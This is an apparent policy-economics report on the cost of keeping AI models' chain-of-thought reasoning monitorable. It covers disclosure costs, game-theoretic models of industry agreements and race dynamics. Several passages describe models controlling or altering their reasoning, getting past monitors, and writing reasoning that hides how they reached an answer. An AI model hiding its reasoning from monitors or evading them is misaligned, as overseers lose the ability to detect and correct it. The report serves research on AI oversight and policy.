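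Developers can choose to avoid other losses of readability. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architecture changes also improve a model's reasoning without written text. A developer can decline those changes, and can choose not to reward brevity or grade the chain of thought. Inc. Russia's report on the research attributes the decline in readability partly to greater capability and partly to design decisions and the wish to save computing power. An agreement can prevent the losses that come from these choices if the companies are willing to give up the savings in computing power.

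Two training methods are harder to classify: reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and training on text written by other models. Both can increase controllability, according to Pachocki and colleagues. Companies choose to use these methods, but modern reasoning models depend so heavily on reinforcement learning that giving it up is hardly realistic. Developers may be able to change how they use the methods and still keep most of the benefit, which would keep the tax modest.

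Models have quickly become better at controlling their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that no frontier model it tested controlled its reasoning in more than 15.4 per cent of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives later results from OpenAI for reasoning 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. Three models are too few to show how much of the increase came from scale, particularly since Astra also had a new architecture. A model that can change its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so to deceive anyone. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor.

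The second study comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't rely on a developer's account of its own models. In May 2026, the institute warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. Taylor and colleagues then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in models the institute tested before release, and in December they reported the weakening described in the first section. Their results make it harder to dismiss OpenAI's findings as peculiar to one company. But a decline across several models could come from shared design choices as easily as from scale, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the decline developers could have avoided.

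Suppose a company turns down recurrent depth to keep its models' reasoning readable, and accepts a slightly more expensive model as a result. If the reasoning would otherwise have stayed readable, the extra spending preserves much of that readability. If better pretraining makes the reasoning harder to read anyway, the same spending preserves less each year, and the company might reasonably put the money into other ways of supervising its models.

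Some losses of monitorability may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that hadn't been degraded. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one, which was the danger in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

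If this works on frontier models, a developer could adopt an efficient design and then pay for one more stage of training, which would probably be much cheaper than giving up the design. But a model that does most of its thinking internally might learn to write a chain of thought that predicts its answer well but leaves out how it got there. That may be enough to catch a harmful answer, though it would be less useful to an investigator who wanted to know why the model gave it.

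### The comparison that nobody has published

To measure the cost of readable reasoning properly, a company would have to build the same frontier model twice, once with readable reasoning and once without, using the same data and computing power. No company has published such a comparison. The second training run would occupy chips the company wants for its next model and produce a model it might never sell.

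Comparing a new model with its predecessor is no substitute. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved half of the tasks, Astra would have solved about 90 per cent. Astra's looped layers may account for some of that advantage, but more capable models also tend to write out less of their reasoning. The two models come from different companies and differ in their data, size and training, so outsiders cannot work out how much looping contributed.

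Developers compare designs on small models and extrapolate from the results before they commit to a large one. OpenAI presumably did this before it adopted recurrent depth. These private estimates could still be wrong in either direction. An advantage that is clear at 3 billion parameters may shrink in a model a hundred times larger. But engineers have been refining the ordinary transformer since 2017 and have had much less practice with latent designs, so early comparisons may understate how well latent designs will eventually perform.

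Even a comparison of two models that differed only in whether their reasoning was readable wouldn't measure the rivalry cost, which depends on how many customers would leave for a company that had made the other choice. The companies that know most about both parts of the cost have little reason to share their figures, because knowing how much a new design saves would help competitors decide whether to copy it.

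## What does disclosure to outsiders cost?

A developer can also be transparent without changing its model, by publishing test results, describing how it built the model, or letting outsiders examine it. The model stays as capable and as cheap to run as before, so disclosure avoids the handicaps described in the previous section. Its costs come from the work of disclosing and from what rivals, customers and courts do with the information.

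### Giving away trade secrets

Some facts are worth much more to competitors than others. Davies and Bearman list 21 things that a developer could report about monitorability and score each from 1 to 5 on how realistic it is that companies would agree to report it. A low score means that the information is commercially sensitive and that companies don't already publish anything like it. Most test results score 3 or 4. A description of the model's architecture and the amount of training pressure the developer put on the chain of thought both score 2. A developer may therefore give up fairly little by telling outsiders that a model has become harder to monitor, while keeping the reason a trade secret.

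These scores are judgements, and only the top and bottom of the scale are defined. But they fit what companies have said. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would "generally seek" to share architectures with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that this information carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

A rival wants to know a company's architecture because testing new designs is expensive. A company may try a hundred ideas before it finds one that still works in a large model. A rival that learns which idea worked can skip testing the others.

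Redwood Research concedes that its reporting proposal would give away some intellectual property, and suggests ways to limit this. Companies could report a model's opaque serial depth, which is the number of computing steps it can take in sequence without writing anything readable. They could express it as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is already public. A reader who learns that a new model is five times as deep would know that it could do far more hidden reasoning, but not how the company built it. Outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Rivals would still get a useful hint that the company had invested in a deep design.

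An agreement reduces the competitive cost of disclosure for some companies more than others. If every developer disclosed its architecture, each would give up its own secrets and learn everyone else's. This exchange would hurt the company with the best design and help the one with the worst.

### Letting rivals copy the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but withheld the raw text. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

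A company can train its own model on text written by a better model, a technique called distillation. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it includes the steps that lead to an answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used R1, a model it released in 2025, to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by having it practise on problems, without R1's examples, it solved only 47 per cent. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival could do the same with any reasoning that a company publishes.

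The cost of disclosure to outsiders doesn't shrink the way the formula for rivalry cost would suggest. Even if all the leading developers publish their models' reasoning, a weaker competitor with nothing worth copying can train on all of it, which gives it a cheap way to catch up.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still limit what outsiders see. In late 2026, Davies and Bearman gave each of them a partial mark for access to raw reasoning and architecture. One common reason for a partial mark is that a company provides summaries instead of the full text. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and read everything it writes.

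Developers sometimes make exceptions and share raw reasoning. Several gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind says it may let evaluators read raw reasoning when a specific safety question justifies it. In October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents, with plain-language interpretations beside the original text. A few excerpts are of little use to a rival that needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement can read far more without passing it on. Most of the competitive harm from copying therefore comes from showing raw reasoning to everyone.

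### Staff time and delay

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much work thorough disclosure takes. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023, giving AI developers one point for each of 100 types of information they make public. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the researchers gave companies four weeks to write a report covering all 100 items, and up to two more weeks if they asked. Companies needed the time to gather information from different teams and decide what they could release. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

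Suppose ten people work full time on such a report for six weeks, and each costs the company $500,000 a year. The report then costs about $580,000. That is about 1 per cent of the $60 million a year that readable reasoning costs the coding company in the earlier example. The burden would be much larger for a small developer. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, told the Index that its flagship model cost $7 million to $8 million to build, so a report at this price would add nearly 8 per cent to that cost. Writer still earned one of the Index's highest scores.

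In 2021, the European Commission estimated what its proposed AI Act would cost suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a typical system worth €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification a further €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. This percentage is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would pay for transparency, because the estimate covers many other duties and the cost of documenting a frontier model doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the model's price.

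Delay could hurt a leading developer more than wages do. The best model typically leads for seven weeks, so an outside review that delays its release by two weeks uses up more than a quarter of that lead. But a review that runs alongside the company's own tests may cause no delay. Redwood Research suggests that outside experts review a company's evidence about every six months, which would let most releases go ahead without waiting for a review. Some developers have now promised to let evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could also start long before a model is finished, though they would take up more of the staff's time.

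### Making faults public

Disclosure can give opponents material for a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. They also think reporting a model's risks could make it easier for injured customers to sue. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of this gap, but a simpler reason is that good capability scores help sell a model.

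The damage disclosure does to a company's reputation depends on what the company reveals. Davies and Bearman think the most direct evidence of failure is real cases in which a model got past its monitors, and they expect developers to resist publishing them. Companies can work under a rule that requires them to report failures, as airlines and nuclear plants already do.

A government considering a disclosure rule should treat lost customers and reputational damage differently from the other costs of disclosure. Staff time spent on a report can't be recovered. When customers leave because they have learned that a model is hard to monitor, the company loses revenue, but the customers avoid a product they wouldn't have bought had they known. Reputational damage does harm society when it falls on the wrong company. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more faults than one that barely tests,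 so if both publish everything they know, the careful developer may look worse.

### Why silence doesn't prove bad news

A company that publishes nothing may be hiding a bad result, or it may have a decent result that isn't worth the cost of publishing. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, modelled this choice in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In his model, a manager has private information about the company's value and can either reveal it truthfully, at a cost, or stay silent. Investors value a silent company at the average value of all the companies they expect to stay silent.

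If disclosure cost nothing, almost every company would disclose. The best ones would do it first, because they are worth more than the average. That would lower the average for the rest, so the best of those would disclose too, and so on until only the worst company was left. When disclosure has a cost, this process stops partway, when the next company would gain less from disclosing than it would cost.

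Suppose that companies' monitorability scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each point customers believe a company has is worth $1 million to it. Publishing the score costs $20 million, mainly because rivals learn from it. Companies that score above 40 will then publish, and those that score below 40 will keep quiet. Customers assume that a silent company has the average score of the silent companies, which is 20, so keeping quiet is worth $20 million. A company with a score of 50 publishes because it ends up with $30 million, while a company with a score of 30 keeps quiet because publishing would leave it with only $10 million. At a score of 40, both choices are worth $20 million.

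Customers can conclude that a company that doesn't publish a test score is probably worse than one that does. But they can't tell whether the silent company scored 39 or 2, or, in practice, whether it ran the test at all.

If publishing costs *c* and each point is worth *v*, companies in this example publish when their score is above 2*c*/*v*. With points worth $1 million each, the results are:

| Cost of publishing | Companies that publish | Average score of silent companies |
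|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Those above 2 | 1 |
| $10 million | Those above 20 | 10 |
| $20 million | Those above 40 | 20 |
| $40 million | Those above 80 | 40 |
| $50 million or more | None | 50 |

Most monitorability scores probably belong near the top of this table, because they take little extra work to report and reveal little about how a company built its model. If customers cared about the scores, they would have good reason to suspect a company that withheld them. A company's refusal to publish its architecture is much weaker evidence that its model is hard to monitor, because the architecture may be very valuable to rivals.

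The model assumes that publishing costs the same whatever the score. If a poor score also invites lawsuits, companies with poor scores have an extra reason to keep quiet, and customers should be more suspicious of silence. The model also assumes that customers can compare companies' scores. Davies and Bearman found that developers use different tests and definitions, so customers often can't.

In Verrecchia's model, a company publishes a poor result only if publishing costs it very little. Yet in 2026 OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability, and Google DeepMind described monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models". Publishing may have cost them little. OpenAI had also been reporting how much the chain of thought helps its monitors since GPT-5.4 in March, so people would have noticed if it had stopped. Or perhaps neither company expected to lose many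 customers over what it disclosed.

### High cost or weak demand?

In the example, the score below which companies stay silent depends only on the ratio of the cost of publishing to the value of a point. That score is 40 whether publishing costs $20 million and a point is worth $1 million, or publishing costs $2 million and a point is worth $100,000. Counting silent companies therefore can't show whether disclosure is expensive or too few people reward it.

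The Transparency Index's average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Much of the fall comes from changes to the Index rather than from companies becoming less open. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

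The set of companies in the Index also changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new to the Index and all scored well below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, which would make the fall roughly half as large. Fewer companies cooperated, with fourteen developers writing reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and seven a year later. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest, and advised readers to interpret the fall with care.

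IBM scored 95 on the Index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but disclosure may cost IBM less than it would cost OpenAI. IBM reported to the Index that its model cost about $10 million to build, so it presumably has fewer expensive secrets to protect. Wan and colleagues found that the companies thought to use the most computing power for training were the most secretive about it, as one would expect if secrets are worth more at the frontier.

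Weak demand better explains why companies had not published other kinds of information, because they released it when the academics who compile the Index asked, which they probably would not have done if secrecy had been worth much to them. In the 2024 Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft, and at the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the academics had asked.

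Davies and Bearman's audit of monitorability reporting also gives little support to the idea that cost is the main obstacle to disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully report uplift, which is how much better a monitor does when it can read the model's chain of thought as well as its actions. All three report only part of what the audit asks for on how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing, and how much harmful behaviour monitors catch. Yet uplift scores lower than the catch rate on both ease of reporting and how willing companies would be to report it. If cost decided what companies publish, they would probably have reported the catch rate fully first. Some of the partial marks also reflect how demanding the audit is. For example, no company reports a full set of faithfulness tests, but no standard set exists.

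Developers would probably disclose most monitorability scores if a law or a large customer required it, and doing so would put them at little competitive disadvantage. They would resist much more if they had to disclose architectures, training methods or raw reasoning.

### When disclosure pays

Business customers have the clearest reason to reward disclosure, since they often have to answer for a model's mistakes. In the 2025 Index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. They earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they built their models. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data.

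Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that buyers who can't get this information rely on contract terms and build their own tests. Separate tests are wasteful when many buyers are checking the same model. If 200 customers each spend $10,000 checking something the developer could have told them, they spend $2 million in total, more than three times the report's $580,000 cost. A developer that published the answer might recover its costs through higher prices or quicker sales.

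None of this proves that disclosure wins customers. IBM and Writer may disclose more because they have less to hide, and Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39. One company refused to take part in the Index, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for developers that focus on businesses. Customers who ask about training data may not care whether anyone can read a model's reasoning.

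Early warning is a more direct benefit. Davies and Bearman cite METR's attempt to find gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, which exposed weaknesses in what monitors cover. A company that learns of such a gap from an evaluator can close it before an agent causes damage. It benefits even if nobody else outside the company hears about the gap, so early warning gives it a reason to let evaluators in but not to let them publish what they find.

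## When does the cost lead a developer to break an agreement?

In game theory, a company defects when it drops a measure that an agreement requires, whether openly or in secret. A simple game with invented numbers shows how the own cost and the rivalry cost tempt a company to defect, and why a company that wouldn't adopt a measure before its rivals might still keep an agreement.

### Five developers and one decision

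In a simple example, five developers of equal size each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable. Each one that does makes all five better off by 1 unit, say $100 million a year, perhaps because there are fewer accidents to scare customers away from AI. An adopter pays its own cost, *a*, plus the part of the rivalry cost, *r*, that comes from rivals that haven't adopted. If nobody adopts, everyone gets 0.

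If *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, a company that adopts alone gains 1 and loses 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2. It will therefore adopt regardless of what the others do, so the companies don't need an agreement.

If *r* rises to 2, a lone adopter still gains 1 but bears a cost of 2.5, for a net loss of 1.5. If all four rivals adopt too, it gains 5 and bears only its own cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 4.5, compared with 4 if it had stayed out. This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to adopt as long as it can count on the others to do the same.

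With *a* at 3 and *r* at 2, each of the five companies gets 2 if they all adopt the measure. But a company that drops it while the others keep it saves 3 and gives up only 1 in benefits, so it gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma because every company has the same incentive to drop the measure, but if they all do, each gets 0 instead of 2.

Finally, if *a* is 8, the companies lose 3 each even when everyone adopts, so they have no reason to sign or keep an agreement. The measure may still be worth having. If each of five companies spared the public 10 units of harm by adopting it, the total harm avoided would be 50, and the companies would lose 15 in total. But they would need a reason other than profit to adopt it.

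| Own cost and rivalry cost | Payoff from adopting alone | Payoff if all five adopt | Payoff from staying out while four adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 2 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 and 2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 and 2 | −9 | −3 | 4 |

Once all its rivals have adopted, a company in this game will adopt too unless its own cost is more than the 1 it gets back from adopting. An agreement is therefore enough by itself when *a* is below 1. When *a* is between 1 and 5, the companies still gain from an agreement, but something has to stop them from breaking it.

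The coordination problem that Delaney and colleagues describe fits the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma equally well. Which one the industry is in depends on whether a company would still want to drop a transparency measure after all its rivals had adopted it, and no developer has published the figures needed to determine this.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

Companies can fail to reach an agreement that all of them want. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, modelled responsible development as a choice between cooperating and defecting in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their model, a company weighs each outcome by how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. In the assurance game above, a developer does 0.5 better by adopting if all the others adopt and 1.5 worse if none do, so it should adopt only if it is more than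 75 per cent sure that the others will.

The agreement also needs almost every company to take part. If one of the five companies stays out, the other four are no better off keeping the measure than dropping it. If two stay out, each of the remaining three would gain 0.5 by leaving.

Askell and colleagues say companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more when they all cooperate, and lose more when they all defect. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little when others fail to reciprocate and gains little when it fails to reciprocate itself. They add that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. A company does this automatically when it keeps a promise to publish monitorability scores, but not when it keeps a promise about unreleased architectures.

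### What a lone defector can take from its rivals

So far in the game, adopters lose when a rival undercuts them, but the rival gains nothing. In a real market, many of the lost customers would go to the defector. If this raises the defector's payoff by *g*, a company that leaves an otherwise complete agreement in the assurance game gets 4 + *g*, compared with 4.5 for staying. The agreement therefore fails once *g* exceeds 0.5.

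When one company leaves, each of the four remaining adopters has four rivals, one of them without the measure, and loses a quarter of *r*, or 0.5. Together they lose 2. The defector gains by leaving if it captures more than a quarter of that total, which is a low threshold.

When *r* is only 0.3, the four adopters lose a total of 0.3. Even if the defector captured all of it, it wouldn't benefit from leaving. A high rivalry cost therefore both discourages companies from going first and increases what they can gain by leaving an agreement. A complete agreement removes the cost for everyone inside it, but a company that leaves can win customers from those that stay.

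### When cheating takes time to discover

The one-off game leaves out the fact that companies compete for years, and one that cheats today may lose the benefits of the agreement when the others find out. Suppose each company earns *R* per period while everyone complies. A defector earns *T* per period until the others discover it, after *L* periods. The agreement then collapses, and everyone earns *P* per period from then on.

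The companies also care less about distant profits than about immediate ones. If a payoff one period away is worth only a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, then *d* is called the discount factor. A company that complies for ever has an income worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. A defector's is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*^*L*) + *P* × *d*^*L*] / (1 − *d*)

and comparing the two shows that complying pays as long as

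*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *R* = 10, *P* = 6 and a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the right-hand side is 0.2 if cheating raises a company's payoff to 11, and the agreement holds as long as cheating would be detected within about 15 quarters. If cheating raises the payoff to 18, the right-hand side is two-thirds, and cheating would have to be detected in fewer than four quarters. A company that could sell an unreadable model for a year before anyone noticed would then gain slightly by doing so.

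At a factor of 0.9 per quarter, a dollar of profit a year away is worth about 66 cents now. That is far steeper discounting than interest rates alone would justify, but *d* also has to cover the chance that the agreement will no longer matter by then, because the technology has changed or the company has gone out of business. The table gives the number of quarters of undetected cheating that the agreement can survive.

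| Defector's payoff, *T* | *d* = 0.7 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.5 | 15.3 | 52.8 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

For the five developers, the agreement is easier to sustain under the formula than in the one-off game. In the assurance game with *g* at 1, leaving beats staying by only 0.5 per period, and the defector risks losing 4.5 per period once the agreement collapses. With *d* at 0.9, the agreement holds even if cheating goes undetected for almost 22 quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit is between six and seven quarters if the defector takes nothing from its rivals, and fewer than four if it captures the whole 2 that they lose. When *a* is 8, patience doesn't help sustain the agreement, because the companies are better off after it collapses.

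The formula assumes that everyone can recognise cheating when they find it. Askell and colleagues warn that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, and that a company may defect without meaning to. Monitorability is especially prone to this problem. If models become harder to monitor as they improve, as Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect, a company whose monitorability scores fall may have secretly rewarded short reasoning or may have just trained a better model. Rivals could destroy an agreement that nobody had broken if they treated every drop as cheating, but excusing every drop would give a cheat more time.

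### Would the others really walk away?

The threat of collapse only works if the companies would carry it out, and that would hurt them too. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in treaties between countries in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Under the harshest strategy, called grim, every country defects forever after a single violation. Barrett objects that countries can renegotiate. They would all be better off restarting the treaty after a violation, and they know this in advance, so nobody believes the threat.

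He therefore looked for a punishment that the others would want to carry out. In his version, the cheat has to make amends by cooperating for a period while the others defect, and then everyone resumes cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma with five developers, suppose one has cheated and now offers to make amends. If the other four drop the measure while the cheater keeps it, they get 1 each. If they forgive the cheater at once, they get 2 each. They therefore have a good reason to forgive, and a developer that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating.

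If the own cost rises from 3 to 4, each of the five companies gets only 1 when everybody complies, which is no more than the four get while they punish. This drop in the agreement's value means the four gain nothing by forgiving, so their threat to punish becomes believable and the agreement becomes easier to enforce.

Barrett proved that, in his model, a large number of countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. In one of his examples, even three countries are too many. In another, 150 countries can sustain it, but each gives up 149 to receive 150.

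High stakes don't always make agreements fail, though the rule is often put that way. The stakes were high in protecting the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to do it. Barrett explains that the benefits of banning the harmful chemicals were so large, relative to the cost, that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country imposed one, so the treaty added little for those countries. In the terms of the game, the benefit to them was greater than their own cost and rivalry cost combined.

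He also considered countries that always keep their promises but are free not to make any. In one example with five countries, two sign and three stay out, and those that stay out do better. By the same reasoning, four of the five developers in the prisoner's dilemma sign and get 0.5 each, while the fifth stays out and gets 4. None of the four will leave, because the remaining three would then lose money and give up the measure, leaving everyone with 0. The outsider won't join, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. Each of the four would rather be the outsider, so the developers may wait a long time for one another to sign.

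According to VoxEU, Barrett's earlier work predicted that environmental agreements would be "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". For AI developers, a shallow agreement might require every company to report how monitorable its models are, while a deep one might ban latent reasoning but attract only a few companies. Barrett argues in a later article that countries will often do better with broad, shallow agreements. If the same is true of AI developers, an agreement limited to disclosure could be better than a ban that few companies join.

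Barrett pointed out that his result doesn't transfer neatly to companies. No court can make countries keep a treaty, but companies can sign a contract that courts will enforce if the law allows them to cooperate. If it doesn't, they may be unable to negotiate openly, which would also make it hard for them to agree to forgive a company that cheats.

A further difficulty, which Barrett's model leaves out, is that some transparency measures can't be dropped and resumed quickly to punish a rival. A company can stop publishing a report immediately, but it can't switch to an unreadable architecture for one quarter and then switch back. Punishments unrelated to the measure may be more practical. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out, which harmed its members much less than giving up on the ozone layer would have.

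### What race models add

In the games so far, how much a company will give up for openness doesn't depend on whether it is winning. In race models, it can. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

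How much each team minds losing is called its enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams settle on

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams, or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With five teams, full enmity and *μ* (the importance of capability relative to cutting corners) set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Changed separately, halving enmity lowers that chance to 60 per cent, and reducing the number of teams to two lowers it to 50 per cent. If *μ* is 5, capability matters so much more than cutting corners that the teams take no risks. A transparency measure that slows development works like safety in this model, so developers will drop less of it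 when doing so gives them little advantage.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

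This is compatible with Askell and colleagues' claim that openness builds trust, because the two papers concern different kinds of information. A developer has more reason to keep its models' reasoning readable if it learns that its rivals are doing so, and more reason to stop if it learns that its closest rival is two weeks behind. Companies that want an agreement to last would therefore do better to share evidence of compliance than details of their next model's abilities. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an evaluator's report on a new model tends to reveal both.

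The model also suggests that a leader can adopt a measure and stay ahead only if the resulting delay is shorter than its lead. A 1.2x training handicap would usually cause a delay shorter than the lead, while a 3x handicap would usually cause a longer one. Askell and colleagues likewise expect close competition to make cooperation harder.

Armstrong and colleagues' model describes a single race with one winner, and its percentages aren't forecasts. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also doubt that going first is always an advantage. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if that benefit is large enough, companies have little reason to hurry.

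### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which should help an agreement hold. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that a few countries should be able to gain a lot by cooperating, though success isn't assured. It gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members. But Barrett found that no fixed number counts as small. In the prisoner's dilemma above, his condition would allow at most four developers.

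The assumption that all the companies are equal is clearly false. If one developer in the assurance game has an own cost of 3, perhaps because it has invested heavily in looped models, it will stay out, since joining would cut its payoff from 4 to 2. The other four are then indifferent between keeping the measure and dropping it, so one unusual company can nearly break an agreement that suits everyone else.

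The other four developers could pay the fifth to join. The fifth would lose 2 by adopting, while the others would gain 1.5 each, or 6 in total. A direct payment between competitors might look bad, but they could achieve something similar by sharing research that makes readable models cheaper.

Companies outside an agreement may also see it differently from the outsider in Barrett's model. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

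An outsider that can ignore the agreement benefits from it, as in Barrett's model. Gomez's worry makes sense if the leaders' standards later become compulsory, because a small company would then have to pay for measures designed for much larger ones. The same report describes Donald Trump's argument that slowing down would let China get ahead. In his argument, China is an outsider that nobody can force to comply, which corresponds to a defector with a large *g* in the game.

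Companies' beliefs about the end of the race may matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours (2026), which gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, argues that a pause would set a company back much further if AI research were automated. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its rivals would get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all AI research, that rival might make several months' progress in the same time, and the gap would keep growing.

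In the repeated game, a belief like this raises *T*, because cheating might win a lasting lead, and lowers *d*, because a company that falls behind may never get another chance. If *T* is 30 and *d* is 0.7, with the other numbers as before, the agreement survives only if someone discovers the cheating within about seven weeks. Askell and colleagues say that very fast progress would make the situation more like a one-off game, which is the least favourable case for cooperation.

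The belief doesn't have to be true to have this effect. High stakes don't always push companies towards cheating, though. If they thought the agreement's collapse would be disastrous for them too, and *P* were −20 instead of 6, then with *T* at 18 and *d* at 0.9 the agreement would hold even if cheating could go undetected for nearly 15 quarters, instead of fewer than four. Two executives who both expect AI to transform the world may therefore act in opposite ways, depending on whether they are more afraid of losing the race or of what an unmonitored model might do.

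### Company policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for their competitors' behaviour in their safety policies. These policies cover safeguards against dangerous models in general, not readable reasoning in particular, but they show how the companies think about accepting a disadvantage that their competitors don't.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that this provision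 drew criticism. 80,000 Hours summarizes the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which omits these conditions.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to its new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause appears to have still been in force.

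The clause works partly as a threat. A rival that gained customers by skipping safeguards would lose some of that advantage if OpenAI relaxed its own requirements in response. Because OpenAI has promised to announce any change, the rival would know why it was happening. But any leading developer could trigger the clause, including one that has promised nothing. A single careless company that the threat doesn't deter could therefore give OpenAI grounds to lower its requirements, and other developers might follow.

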